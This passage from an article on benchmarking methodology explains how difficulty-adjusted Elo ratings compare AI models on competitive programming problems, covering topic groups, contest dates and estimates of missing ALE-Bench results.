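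The model solved twice as large a share of the two-pointers problems, but they were much easier. A rough calculation shows how the ratings correct for difficulty. If all the segment-tree problems had a difficulty of 2629, a 37% solve rate would correspond to a rating of 2629 + 400 × log₁₀(0.37 / 0.63), or about 2537. The same calculation for the two-pointers problems gives about 1968. The published ratings are slightly lower, probably because difficulties vary within each group and the prior pulls both values down.

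The derivation still holds within each group, where a system's rating depends only on how many problems it solves. The difficulties on the right side of the equation differ between groups, so systems in different groups can have the same solve rate but different ratings.

Errors in the difficulties matter more when systems attempt different problems, because an error can then give one system an advantage. On a fixed set, a wrong difficulty changes everyone's rating but never the order. A problem that is moderately hard for people may be very hard for a model. In OpenAI's test contests, o3 failed all 1,162 attempts at each of two problems with listed difficulties of only 1900 and 2000. A system whose set included many problems like these would get too low a rating.

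A model's rating can also depend on the dates of the contests. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 in more recent contests. They suggest that problem writers may have started choosing problems that AI handles badly, to discourage cheating. Testing a model only on earlier contests would then give it a higher rating than testing it on later ones, even after the correction for difficulty.

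Researchers who study people face a similar choice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses Codeforces ratings to follow contestants over time because the ratings account for opponents' strength. The ratings are relative, so they would not rise if everyone improved by the same amount. For the finals of two other competitions, the study uses problems solved or points earned and statistically removes the average differences between years.

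The same kind of adjustment would work for an ALE-Bench run with missing results. Suppose someone tested o4-mini-high on only the 23 problems from short contests. Its average would be 1677, compared with 1520 on all 40 problems. The other three models averaged 54 points more on the short contests than on the full set, so subtracting 54 points would give an estimated full average of 1623.

That is closer but still 103 points too high. The adjustment assumes that short contests are easier for every model by the same amount, but o4-mini-high gains more from them than the others do. Fitted Elo ratings rely on the same kind of assumption, that each problem has one difficulty for all models. They can make incomplete results easier to compare, but running the missing problems is more reliable when possible.
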